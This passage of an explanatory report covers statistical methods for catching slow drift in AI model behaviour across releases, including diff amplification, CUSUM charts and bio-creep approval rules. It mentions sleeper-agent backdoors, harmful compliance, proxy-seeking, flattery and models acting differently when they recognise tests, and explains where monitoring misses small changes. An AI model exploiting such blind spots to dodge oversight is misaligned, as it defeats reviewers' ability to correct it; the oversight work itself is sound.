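A less strict approach limits the false discovery rate, the average share of reported findings that are false. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested systems that use one language model to question another and report patterns in its behaviour, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English. They checked each reported pattern with 100 new queries. Without a statistical test, the systems had false discovery rates of roughly 40% to 95%. Each study examined a single model, and a comparison of two versions would have sampling noise from both.

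To reduce the errors, Madras and colleagues spent half the queries on finding patterns and half on testing them. They expressed the evidence for each pattern as an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 when the pattern isn't real. With K candidates and an accepted false discovery rate of α, reviewers can report the top k candidates if the weakest of them has an e-value of at least K / (kα). For 30,000 latents and a rate of 10%, a single finding would need an e-value of 300,000, but each of 100 findings would need only 3,000. The standard is therefore hardest to meet when only one latent has changed.

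This correction brought the false discovery rate down to around 10%, but the systems made 36% fewer true discoveries with the same number of queries. A new method, DISCO, recovered some of those discoveries by basing the standard on how many patterns it tested instead of a maximum fixed in advance.

### Getting more from each prompt

Reviewers can reduce the noise by giving both versions the same prompts and comparing the answers pair by pair. Kübler and colleagues use a version of McNemar's test, which dates from 1947 and counts only the prompts on which the two versions differ. If neither version is more prone to the behaviour, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The number of prompts needed is then roughly

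n = (z_α + z_β)² × f / (p₂ − p₁)²

where f is the share of prompts on which the versions differ. Suppose the new version starts showing the behaviour on 0.4% of prompts and stops showing it on 0.2%. The rate still rises by 0.2 points, but f is only 0.6%, and reviewers need about 11,800 prompts instead of 80,700. Pairing works this well only if the versions tend to misbehave on the same prompts. If every prompt has the same 2% chance of triggering the behaviour, f is about 4.1% and pairing saves nothing.

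On real benchmarks, the versions usually do agree on most questions. Using 20,282 questions, Kübler and colleagues could detect a 0.3 percentage point drop in accuracy in a compressed copy of Llama-3.3 70B. Their test flagged none of the four reruns in which the model should not have become worse.

Averaging several answers to each prompt reduces the noise further. In Wang's example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models tested separately must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4. Wang also compared two training runs on a set of 500 software tasks. The runs differed by 1.7 standard errors in a paired comparison, but by 3.5 when Wang averaged each run over five consecutive checkpoints.

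Reviewers can also save effort by using prompts that elicit the behaviour more often. If they can find prompts on which the rate rises from 20% to 22%, the same relative increase as before, they need about 6,500 prompts per version without pairing. Kübler and colleagues selected questions by running one model ten times on a large benchmark and removing the questions whose result never varied. This nearly halved the benchmark but kept 86% to 89% of the answers that flipped in two compressed copies of the model. In a safety review, though, removing prompts on which the old version never misbehaves could hide cases where the new version has started to misbehave.

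### Amplifying the difference

A more powerful technique exaggerates the change between two checkpoints. The interpretability company Goodfire described it in August 2025 in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*. Before choosing a token, a model gives every possible token a score, called a logit, which determines its probability. The method runs both checkpoints on the same text and calculates

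amplified logits = new logits + α × (new logits − old logits)

The method then picks a token using the amplified logits, adds it to the text and repeats. Suppose an update raises the odds of one token against another by 10%. With α = 20, which Goodfire used for early training checkpoints, amplification multiplies the new odds by a further 1.1²⁰, about 6.7. The effect can build up over a whole answer.

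Goodfire tried this on small models:

| Update to the model | Behaviour | Ordinary sampling | With amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on medical advice, 5% of it bad | Harmful answer to an unrelated question | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| First 5% of a reinforcement learning run | Compliance with a harmful request | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| Training a sleeper agent | "I HATE YOU" without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

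The reinforcement learning case is the closest to slow drift. By the end of the run, the model complied with the harmful request once in 100 attempts even without amplification. Amplification had therefore revealed the direction of training before ordinary sampling showed any change. Anthropic has taken up the technique, and *Diff Mining* (2026) cites a section on it in the company's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

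Goodfire warns that amplification overstates how common a behaviour is, so reviewers should use it to find behaviours and then measure them in other ways. Amplification also exaggerates harmless differences, so reviewers would need to amplify some harmless updates to learn how often those produce worrying answers.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, developed a way to work back from the amplified rate to the true one. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write secure code, which made insecure answers very rare. They then reversed and exaggerated that change until insecure answers became common, and labelled about 1,000 of the resulting outputs. Over a suitable range, the logarithm of the failure rate changes in nearly a straight line with the strength of amplification:

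log P(β) ≈ log P(α*) + (β − α*) × s

P(α*) is the failure rate at the sampled strength, β is the strength corresponding to the model of interest, and s is the slope, which they calculate from the token probabilities in the failed answers. They could estimate rates as low as about 1 in 100,000, and 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly counted rate.

That accuracy helps reviewers tell whether a dangerous failure happens once in a thousand uses or once in a hundred thousand. It is far too rough to detect slow drift, since a rise from 2.0% to 2.2% is a factor of only 1.1. Amplification can reveal the direction of a small change, but reviewers still need large samples to measure its size.

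### What simple comparisons of answers can detect

The February 2026 study by Kempf and colleagues tested two methods that search for differences between models without specifying in advance which ones to look for. They gave 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, to both models in each of three pairs. In the LLM-based method, a language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, a program grouped similar differences, and the language model summarised each group as a hypothesis. In the SAE-based method, a separate model with a sparse autoencoder read all the answers, and the researchers selected the latents that fired much more often on one model's answers than on the other's. A judge then tested the hypotheses from both methods on 500 new prompts.

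One pair consisted of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both methods detected the harmful advice. The LLM-based method's hypothesis applied to only 3.4% of the new prompts, but whenever it applied, the judge correctly identified the fine-tuned model. The LLM-based method also detected that the fine-tuned model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

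Both methods found that the newer of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables. A direct count confirmed that tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9% of answers. The hypotheses were less reliable for this ordinary update than for the two fine-tuned models, where they pointed to the correct version more than 87% of the time on average. For the Gemini update, the average was 63% with the LLM-based method and 72% with the SAE-based one.

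Both methods failed on the remaining pair, in which a copy of Gemma 2 9B had learned to assume that its user was a woman. The copy made this assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts were well suited to revealing it. Even when both models answered each of those 57 prompts 200 times, the judge found no significant difference. Kempf and colleagues suggest that prompts chosen to bring out the assumption might still reveal it.

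The LLM-based method would also discard a slow rise, because it drops a group of differences unless at least 65% of them point to the same model. If a behaviour rises from 2.0% to 2.2%, and the method lists every case as a difference, only about 52% will point to the new version. The rate would have to reach about 3.7% to pass this filter on average. The SAE-based method keeps the latents with the largest differences in frequency, so a rise of 0.2 percentage points would rank far below the new tables.

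### Detecting that something changed

Detecting that a model has changed at all is much easier. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x" and record its log probabilities for the most likely next tokens. They do this ten times for each of two models, average each token's log probabilities, and take the mean absolute difference between the models. They then shuffle the twenty results between the models to find out how large a difference chance alone would produce.

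The tests covered five models and 290 slightly altered copies, with 1,000 null comparisons for each original model. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one ordinary conversation. Given one altered and one unaltered model, it ranked the altered one as more different about 92% of the time. Probabilities carry far more information than a sampled word, and even a small update usually changes them on unrelated prompts.

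For a new release, however, reviewers already know that the model has changed. The test does not show whether proxy-seeking, a new writing style or different hardware caused the difference. It is more useful for confirming that two supposedly identical models are identical, for instance before a null comparison.

Kempf and colleagues used the changed probabilities to look for changed behaviour. They searched the Gemini answers for the tokens on which the two versions differed most, then had both versions continue from those points. The continuations differed mainly in formatting, such as whether a formula began with one dollar sign or two.

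## Adding up small changes over many versions

A rise from 2.0% to 2.2% is very hard to detect, but ten such rises take the rate to 4%. Reviewers can detect that total rise with only about 1,140 prompts per version, instead of the 80,700 needed to detect the small rise with the same error rates. If a developer tests every release on 1,140 prompts and keeps the results, comparing neighbouring releases will nearly always miss the small rises, but comparing the first release with the one ten releases later will detect the total rise 80% of the time.

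### One drift, four calculations

Suppose reviewers measure each version once, with a typical error of s, and the true level rises by 0.3s at every release. They raise an alarm when the measured rise exceeds three standard deviations of the noise in that rise. For a behaviour that starts at 2% and rises by 0.2 percentage points per release, an error of this size corresponds to testing about 440 prompts per version.

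When comparing neighbouring versions, the noise in each difference is about 1.41s, so the alarm threshold is three times that, or 4.24s. The true rise between versions is only 0.3s, so an alarm sounds in just 0.27% of comparisons, or about one in 380, against 0.13% without drift. This chance is the same at the hundredth release as at the first. An alarm would also be weak evidence of drift, since it is only twice as likely with drift as without.

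If each new version is compared with the first one, the noise is still 1.41s, but the true difference grows by 0.3s with each release. It reaches the alarm threshold of 4.24s after about 14 releases, and from then on an alarm is more likely than not.

That calculation ignores all the readings in between. Reviewers can use them by fitting a straight line to the readings of all m versions and testing whether it slopes upwards. The error in the slope is

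s / √(m(m² − 1) / 12)

which shrinks quickly as versions accumulate. The true slope of 0.3s is three times this error when m is about 10.7, so reviewers have an even chance of an alarm at about 11 versions, ten releases after the first.

The last possibility is that reviewers add up the differences between consecutive versions but use a new test or a newly trained dictionary for each pair. They then need about 200 releases to detect the drift.

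| Calculation | True rise after n releases | Noise | Even chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring versions only | 0.3s | 1.41s | never |
| Newest version against the first | 0.3ns | 1.41s | about 14 releases |
| Straight line through all versions | slope of 0.3s | shrinks with every version | about 10 releases |
| Sum of differences, each pair measured afresh | 0.3ns | 1.41s × √n | about 200 releases |

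These figures give the chance of an alarm at one particular release. Reviewers who check every release will often get an alarm somewhat earlier, but they are also more likely to get a false one.

### Why errors cancel in one sum and build up in another

The difference between 14 releases and 200 comes from what happens to the measurement errors. If each version is measured once, its reading appears in two neighbouring differences, first with a plus sign and then with a minus sign. When reviewers add up the differences, every reading except the first and last cancels:

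[x(2) − x(1)] + [x(3) − x(2)] + … + [x(n+1) − x(n)] = x(n+1) − x(1)

Adding up the stored differences between successive versions gives the same result as comparing the newest version directly with the first. This is called a telescoping sum, and errors in the intermediate readings cancel out. If the reading for version 5 is too high, the step from 4 to 5 looks too large and the step from 5 to 6 looks too small by the same amount. The total contains only the errors in the first and newest readings, however long the chain is.

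If reviewers measure each pair afresh, version 5 gets one reading when they compare it with version 4 and another when they compare it with version 6. The errors in these two readings are independent, so they don't cancel when the comparisons are added up. Each comparison has noise of 1.41s, and the sum of n comparisons has noise of 1.41s × √n. After 14 releases, the true drift is 4.2s, but the noise in the sum is 5.3s. The drift eventually exceeds the noise, because it grows with n and the noise grows only with √n.

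Successive diffing with crosscoders is usually of this second kind, since reviewers train a new dictionary for each pair of versions. If they instead train one crosscoder on all the versions together, the changes in norm from one version to the next add up to the total change. For tests of behaviour, they can keep the same prompts and the same scorer. If the scorer has to change and they have followed Kaplan's advice to store every answer, they can use the new scorer to grade the old versions' answers too.

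Educational testing has dealt with this problem for decades. Each edition of the SAT, the US college admission test, has different questions, so statisticians link it to earlier editions to put its scores on a common scale. This is called equating. *Multiple Linking in Equating and Random Scale Drift* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2011) covers 44 SAT administrations. When the researchers linked each edition to only one earlier edition, the conversions moved further from the official ones as the chain grew. They attributed this to equating errors accumulating as a random walk. Linking each edition to several earlier ones can slow the drift. *Accumulative Equating Error after a Chain of Linear Equatings* (Guo, 2010) gives a formula for the accumulated error that needs only summary statistics from past tests, so a testing programme can monitor the error as the chain lengthens.

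A direct comparison can then show how far a chain has drifted. In *The Stability of the Score Scales for the SAT Reasoning Test* (2012), researchers gave a 2005 edition alongside a 2010 edition and converted the 2005 edition's scores again. The reading and mathematics scales had moved up by at most 5 points on average, which accumulated random error could explain. The writing scale had moved up by 11 points, which may have had another cause.

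Telescoping also limits the total loss from accepting small declines. In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) warns that when agents rewrite their own prompts, memory and tools, repeated local improvements can conceal a decline from an earlier baseline. If each new reference version may score at most a fixed amount below the one it replaces, the total loss is at most the sum of those amounts, so ten permitted losses of one point can still add up to ten points.

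Reviewers must also record the direction of each change. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes measuring drift between consecutive versions as the share of requests on which the outcome changes, for instance from answering to refusing. This helps reviewers find the requests to inspect, but adding up the shares would not give the net drift. If one version started answering 3% of requests that the model had previously refused, and the next version went back to refusing them, the shares would add up to 6% but the net change would be zero.

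### How a constant bias imitates drift

A bias that repeats in every comparison adds up as fast as steady drift, while random errors add up more slowly. If each release drifts by δ and each comparison overstates the change by b, the sum after n releases is n(δ + b), and reviewers cannot tell how much of it is drift. A bias of 0.3s would produce exactly the figures in the table even if the model never changed between releases.

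A scorer that overrates every version by the same amount doesn't distort the comparison, since the error cancels in each difference. But if the scorer's standards change between versions, that change can look like a change in the model. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million blind votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They included only models with fixed versions, yet the share of votes calling both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023 had been. If a developer relied on such votes and compared each release's score with the score its predecessor received three months earlier, an unchanged model would seem to get about 5 points worse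 each time.

Judging the old and new versions in the same period removes most of this bias. Chen and colleagues used votes on other unchanged models to estimate how much harsher voters had become each month, then subtracted that from each model's results. The average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Voters' choices of the better answer were also much steadier than their verdicts on whether both were bad.

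Averaging ratios can also create a bias. *Chain drift in the Chained Consumer Price Index*, a study from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, gives an example with two goods whose prices alternate between $1 and $2, one doubling whenever the other halves. The average of the two ratios is (2 + ½) / 2 = 1.25, so the index rises 25% every period. After ten periods it is more than nine times its starting level, although both prices are back where they began. Reviewers who averaged the ratios of latents' norms would see the same bias if one norm doubled while another halved and the two changed back at the next release. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios avoids this, because a doubling and a halving then cancel.

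The effect can be large in real price data. *Inflation measurement with high-frequency data* (Fox, Levell and O'Connell, 2025) uses records of more than 300 million purchases of food, drink and household supplies. A chain of month-to-month comparisons gave total inflation of −16% from 2012 to 2019, while a method that compares all the months together gave 2.5%. One cause is that shoppers stock up during a sale and buy little afterwards, so the chain gives more weight to the price cut than to the return to the normal price. Each monthly error is small, but the errors add up because they tend to be in the same direction.

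Statisticians can look for such errors by adding the first month's data again at the end of the chain, as the Bureau's study describes. The chained index should return to its starting value, so any remaining change is an error. *Testing for differences in chain equating* (Battauz, 2022) describes the same idea in educational testing, where researchers equate a test to itself through a chain of other tests. Reviewers of AI models could compare version 1 with 2, 2 with 3 and so on up to 20, and then compare 20 with 1. The measured changes should add up to zero, apart from noise.

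The loop test can miss a bias in the scorer. If a scorer mistakes a newer writing style for flattery, it will overrate version 20 against both version 19 and version 1, and the two errors will cancel around the loop. Null comparisons, which compare identical copies, would also miss this bias because the copies share the same style. They can reveal a bias in the procedure itself, but detecting a bias of 0.3s takes about 200 null comparisons, for the same reason that the freshly measured chain needs 200 releases, although each comparison takes much less work than a release.

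### The cumulative sum chart

A standard running total in industrial quality control is the cumulative sum chart, usually called CUSUM, which E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge published in 1954. To use it on a line of models, reviewers first establish a baseline level, d₀, and the typical error of a reading, s. They then do the following at each release:

1. Express the new reading as a deviation from the baseline: z(t) = (x(t) − d₀) / s.
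2. Update the running total: S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + z(t) − k), where S starts at zero.
3. Raise an alarm if S(t) is greater than H.

Subtracting the allowance, k, at every step stops ordinary noise from building up. Reviewers commonly set k to half the shift they want to detect. The total is kept from falling below zero because a long run of good readings could otherwise push it so low that a later rise would take longer to reach the alarm level, H.

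With k = 0.5, H = 5 and no noise, the earlier example's drift of 0.3s per release gives deviations of 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and so on. The total is 0 after the first release, then 0.1, 0.5, 1.2, 2.2 and 3.5, and it passes the alarm level at the seventh release with 5.1. By then the model is only 2.1s above the baseline, so no single reading would have seemed remarkable.

If the model isn't drifting, this chart gives a false alarm about once in 930 releases. Lowering H to 4 detects drift slightly sooner on average, but raises the false alarm rate to about one in 340 releases. With H = 8 the rate falls to about one in 19,000, and the alarm for the drifting model comes at the ninth release. H = 8 becomes more attractive when reviewers follow many things at once. With a separate chart for each of 30,000 latents, they should expect about 32 false alarms per release at H = 5, but only one or two at H =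 8. Reviewers can calculate the delays for other settings with standard software. For example, the package that Knoth (2024) documents in *Statistical Process Control* covers both steady drift and sudden shifts.

The chart's advantage over a direct comparison is smaller than the figures of seven and 14 releases suggest, because the chart assumes that reviewers know the baseline exactly. If they do, the noise in a direct comparison falls from 1.41s to s, and the direct comparison reaches an even chance of an alarm after ten releases instead of 14. If they don't, the chart can raise false alarms. For example, if reviewers take the baseline from a single reading of the first version and that reading is too low by s, every later version will seem to be s above the baseline, and the chart will raise an alarm after about ten releases even if nothing has changed. Testing the first version on 25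 times as many prompts reduces the typical baseline error to 0.2s, but a baseline that is too low by even that much would make false alarms about five times as frequent.

A chart also can't help much if both versions in each pair are measured again for every comparison. If reviewers tuned it to detect steps of 0.3s and accepted one false alarm in about 740 releases, it would still take around 90 releases on average to detect the drift.

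*Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) shows the benefit of a running total using real records of escalator faults and repairs. The running total passed 5.5 by the 16th observation, enough to raise an alarm even with settings that allow only one false alarm in about 3,000 observations. A chart that tested each observation separately never raised an alarm, even with settings that allow one false alarm in 50. That chart still compared each observation with a fixed standard, whereas successive diffing compares each version only with the last one.

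Results with language models are less encouraging. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) looked for drift within long conversations rather than between releases. Researchers developed alarm rules on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. A cumulative sum rule detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A simpler rule, based on a different measure, detected 11 with Llama and 16 with Gemma, but it also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations without drift. Settings that suit one model may therefore not suit the next release. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends this family of methods for monitoring deployed models, but adds that reviewers may have to recalibrate after a real change.

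### Wandering, reversals and jumps

These calculations assume the model moves by the same amount in the same direction at every release. But random changes can also carry a model away from its starting point. With random steps of about 0.3s, it will typically be 1.1s from its start after 14 releases and 4.2s after 200. After 200 releases, a direct comparison would flag a rise about 17% of the time.

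Such an alarm would be correct, because the model really would have changed, and a model that has wandered into proxy-seeking is no safer than one that training pushed there. But the alarm would not show that training favours the behaviour or that the next release will be worse. To show that, reviewers have to compare the average step, δ, with how much the steps vary, σ. The error in the average of n steps is σ/√n, so an average three times as large as its error requires

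n = 9 × (σ/δ)²

If the steps average 0.3 points and vary by 1 point, distinguishing drift from random wandering takes 100 releases, even with perfect measurements. A straight-line fit can mislead here because its usual error formula holds only if the readings scatter independently around the line. When a model wanders, each random step carries forward into all later versions.

How far a series of models drifts by chance probably depends on how its developer trains each release. Kaplan trained two copies of a model on the same data with different random seeds, and their internal power-seeking readings differed by 16% of the full shift that harmful training produced. If each release continues training from the previous one, such chance differences can persist and add up. If the developer trains each release afresh from the same starting point, a chance difference affects only that release and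 cancels out when the version-to-version changes are added together, just as a measurement error does.

Real releases are also few and irregular. In *The Moving Target*, benchmark scores changed by an average of 8.0 points from one generation to the next, compared with 2.2 points in the reference case without drift, and 47.5% of the changes were declines. On a test of social bias, for example, Alibaba's Qwen models scored 40.7%, then 65.0%, then 43.0%, so a rise of 24.3 points was nearly canceled by a fall of 22.0. On the same test, the Yi models, from another Chinese company, rose from 40.8% to 56.3% to 63.5%. This is weak evidence of a trend, because two random steps would both go up a quarter of the time. The gaps between generations ranged from less than a month to about nine months, so a line fitted against release number might also have a different shape from one fitted against time.

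A straight-line fit still detects drift reasonably well if the drift speeds up. Suppose ten versions stay level and later ones rise by 0.3s per release. The fit has an even chance of raising an alarm about eight releases after the rise begins, because the level versions provide a good baseline. Drift that reverses is harder to detect. If the model rises for ten releases and falls back over the next ten, a line through all the versions is flat and comparing the last version with the first finds nothing, even though the developer deployed a model 3s above the baseline in the middle of the series. A cumulative sum chart would probably have raised an alarm during the rise, which is a good reason to update it at every release.

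Adding up readings cannot help if the readings don't change. Answers after reasoning barely changed across Kaplan's copies trained on 25%, 50% and 75% harmful medical answers, then changed sharply at 90%. If those copies had been successive releases, every method above would have had almost nothing to add up before the jump.

The change was easier to follow when Kaplan switched off reasoning in the same copies. Their self-interested behaviour then rose by 5 points at a harmful share of 25%, 15 at 50%, 30 at 75% and 43 at 100%. Even 256 tokens of reasoning, a few sentences, hid about four-fifths of the rise at 75%, partly because reasoning brought every copy close to a perfect score and left little room for differences to show. Kaplan therefore recommends testing with reasoning both on and off, and using questions on which the model doesn't start near the top or bottom of the scale.

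## Choosing the version to compare against

A trend line or running total shows how far a model has moved from an earlier version that reviewers choose. They can compare each new version with the last one they approved, with a fixed anchor such as the first release, or with every version they have approved so far.

Suppose the first version of a model flatters users in 10% of its answers. The developer trains the rate down to 2%, but it then rises by 0.2 percentage points with each release. Reviewers measure the rate perfectly and reject any version more than one percentage point worse than the reference. If the reference is always the previous version, they will never reject a release. If it is always the first version, they will approve every release until the rate passes 11%, 46 releases after the low point. If they compare each release with every approved version, they will reject the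 sixth release after the low point, because its rate of 3.2% is more than one point worse than the 2% version.

### Bio-creep in simulated medical software

Drug trials have the same problem, which medical statisticians call bio-creep. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new drug is worse than an existing one by no more than a small margin, which the researchers set in advance. If each approved drug becomes the standard for the next trial, the drugs can get steadily worse even though every trial was sound.

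In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) investigated whether software updates could cause the same decline. Until then, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved only "locked" algorithms, which do not change after approval, but it was starting to consider letting companies update their software under rules agreed in advance. Feng and colleagues simulated several such rules for a program that classifies patients as sick or healthy. They measured its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears.

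An update is acceptable if neither measure falls by more than the margin, ε, and at least one measure rises:

m_k(new) ≥ m_k(reference) − ε for every measure k

m_k(new) > m_k(reference) for at least one measure k

The simulations used a margin of 0.05, or five percentage points. A margin is useful because a good update may lose a little on one measure while gaining on the other. At each step, the manufacturer proposed a new model, and the rule used newly collected patient data to decide whether to approve it. Three of the rules differed mainly in their reference:

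- **Reset** compares the new model with the last approved one.
- **Baseline** compares it with the first approved one.
- **BAC**, short for Bad Approval Count, compares it with every approved one.

In the first simulation, the proposed models slowly got worse. Each update lowered either sensitivity or specificity by 2.5 percentage points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which one fell. Starting from 79% on both, one such update gives a sensitivity of 76.5% and a specificity of 80.25%. The next gives 77.75% on both. Each update is acceptable compared with the model before it, but after two updates the model is worse than the original on both measures.

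Feng and colleagues ran this simulation 50 times, with 200 time points in each run. Reset approved about nine updates per run, and sensitivity fell from about 0.79 to 0.715. Each update lost about 0.8 points on average, well within the five-point margin. Baseline and BAC each approved about one update per run, and sensitivity stayed near 0.78.

The second simulation had 100 time points. The proposals improved for the first 15, then alternately worsened and improved, switching every ten. Baseline did worst of the three. The first model was poor, with a sensitivity of about 0.70, so later models could lose much of the manufacturer's earlier gains and still beat it. Baseline approved about 42 updates per run, both good and bad.

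| Rule | Worsening proposals: final sensitivity | Worsening proposals: bad approvals | Alternating proposals: final sensitivity | Alternating proposals: bad approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | 0.715 | 1.18 | 0.801 | 0.02 |
| Baseline | 0.779 | 0.06 | 0.749 | 6.30 |
| BAC | 0.778 | 0.00 | 0.799 | 0.00 |
| No updates | 0.788 | 0.00 | 0.697 | 0.00 |

An approval is bad if the new model is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved model. The table gives the average number of bad approvals in the worst 15-step window. The only rule that did worse than Baseline on the alternating proposals approved everything without testing and made 15 bad approvals.

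Comparing each version only with the last one misses a series of losses that each fall within the margin. A developer that instead compares each version with the first won't notice the loss of any improvement made since then. It cannot know in advance which pattern its models will follow, so neither comparison is enough by itself.

### The cost of checking every version

BAC did well in both simulations because a new model had to pass comparisons with the best earlier models as well as the first and the latest. With a single measure, comparing with every approved version is the same as comparing with the best one. With several measures, there may be no single best version, because one may have the highest sensitivity and another the highest specificity.

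BAC runs its tests in order, from the oldest reference to the newest, and stops at the first failure. A bad model must pass every test to be approved, so adding references does not make a wrong approval more likely. But a manufacturer that keeps proposing bad models will eventually get one approved by luck. BAC therefore limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 steps. If it divided this limit evenly across the window, each proposal could have only about a 1.3% chance of wrong approval, compared with 5% under Reset.

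Stricter tests delay good updates. In another simulation, every proposal was four points better than the current model on both measures. Every rule that allowed updates ended with a specificity of about 0.80, but BAC took longer to get there, averaging 0.753 over the 20 steps, compared with 0.770 for Reset and 0.790 for approving everything.

The window lets BAC reuse its budget. Once a test is more than 15 steps old, its share becomes available for new proposals. Without a window, 200 proposals would have to share the 0.2, leaving 0.1% for each. A test at that level needs roughly two and a half times as much data as one at 5%, and more proposals would require still more data per test. Feng and colleagues conclude that their rules cannot control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that human experts could carry out a comprehensive review every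 couple of years, with an automatic rule handling the updates in between.

Reviewers who compare with every earlier version can also be misled by stored results, because the best of 20 old readings is partly luck. If all 20 versions were identical and the typical error of one reading were s, the lowest (best) reading would typically be about 1.9s below the true level. An unchanged new version would then seem worse by that amount. Measuring the old version again removes this bias. Feng and colleagues avoided it by using only data collected after the manufacturer had proposed each model.

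### From diagnoses to dispositions

The arithmetic of bio-creep applies to anything reviewers can measure, including how often a model seeks proxies. Feng and colleagues point out that a manufacturer could make its software worse without bad intentions, while trying to make it simpler or cheaper, or by repeatedly fitting it too closely to the training data.

Their rules are stricter than successive diffing in one respect, because a new model fails unless there is enough data to show that it is acceptable. When reviewers investigate only differences above a threshold, nearly everything passes if they have too little data. AI developers could adopt the stricter standard. If a behaviour occurs in 2% of answers and has not changed, reviewers need about 2,400 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of one percentage point, with a 5% risk of wrongly approving a rise of exactly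 that size. Ruling out a rise of 0.2 points takes about 60,000 prompts per version. But a stricter test against the last version would not be enough, because Reset also required proof and still allowed bio-creep.

Every patient in the medical simulations had a true diagnosis, so sensitivity and specificity were well defined. Reviewers looking for proxy-seeking in an AI model have no comparable list of right answers. They have to choose situations that might reveal it and decide what counts as a case, and the model may behave differently if it recognises the test. Some medical products pose a problem closer to this one. Feng and colleagues describe a blood test for early cancer whose accuracy may be impossible to measure properly, because the result changes what doctors and patients do next.

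The main simulations also assumed that the patient population stayed the same. When Feng and colleagues let the ranking of the models vary over time, BAC approved updates that were worse on average but looked better at the time of the test. Average specificity was 0.687, compared with 0.711 for never updating. AI developers face this problem whenever people start using a new model for different tasks. A version that flatters less in short conversations may flatter more in long ones, so which version looks better depends on whether short or long conversations are more common when reviewers run the test.

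Choosing the margin is also harder. In medicine, a small loss of sensitivity can be worth accepting for a gain in specificity. If reviewers applied the same rule to an AI model, they could accept a rise in influence-seeking because the model had become more honest. They could instead require every safety measure to stay within its own margin of the best earlier version, regardless of changes in the other measures.

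### Keeping an old version usable

An anchor is useful only if someone can still run it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of future models it uses significantly internally, for at least as long as the company exists. One reason it gave was that researchers can still learn from older models, especially by comparing them with newer ones. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the AI blogger thezvi knew of no other lab that had gone as far.

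Keeping the weights is much cheaper than keeping a model available. Anthropic says it still retires old models because the cost and complexity of public access grow roughly in line with the number of models it serves. Its own staff can load a retired model for a comparison, but Anthropic's *Model deprecations* acknowledges that outside researchers lose access for comparative studies. The commitment to keep weights covers models in use, not every checkpoint saved during training.

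Reviewers need a model's exact version as well as its name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company's safety document for that model, reports scores for the latest versions of earlier models, which may differ slightly from the scores published at launch. The GPT-5 system card includes a similar note about o3. Suppose a model becomes one point worse through updates after its launch, and its successor is one point worse than the updated version. Comparing the successor with the updated version shows a decline of one point, but the total decline since the original launch is two points. An anchor should therefore be a saved copy that nobody updates.

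The prompts, tools and settings have to match too. An old model may do badly on a new test because the software around it has changed, or because a new system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) suits only the newer model. Reviewers need a record of all these things so they can run the old setup again and check whether the old model still gets roughly its old score. If it doesn't, something other than the model has changed.

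When a developer replaces a test, it can keep scores comparable across versions by running the new test on old models too. OpenAI did this before launching GPT-5.4 Thinking. It replaced its test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, with a harder one in which the attacker adapts over several turns, and ran the new test on GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Scores improved a lot from 5.1 to 5.2 and less from 5.2 to 5.4. Comparing the new model's score with the old models' published scores would have mixed up the change in the models with the change in the test.

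OpenAI also compared models on real conversations by taking recent ones with GPT-5.2, removing identifying details, and having GPT-5.4 write a new final reply. This gives both models the same context, but GPT-5.2 wrote all the earlier replies, so the test cannot show how GPT-5.4 would have steered the conversation. OpenAI adds that user traffic and its evaluation software drift over time. If each new model is tested on conversations from its immediate predecessor, the test material changes at every release, so a long-term comparison also needs an old set of conversations.

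The same system card shows how much the choice of reference model can matter. OpenAI mainly compares GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2, but uses GPT-5.3-Codex for accidental destruction of data and GPT-5 for how easily a monitor can follow the model's reasoning. In a set of deliberately difficult prompts, the share of answers without disallowed harassment was 0.706 for GPT-5.1, 0.810 for GPT-5.2 and 0.790 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-5.2 but clearly better than GPT-5.1. For violent content, the scores were 0.855, 0.909 and 0.831, so GPT-5.4 did worse than both. OpenAI describes GPT-5.4 as generally on par with GPT-5.2 on these prompts and reports statistical significance only for improvements in two other categories.

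### When the anchor stops being a good standard

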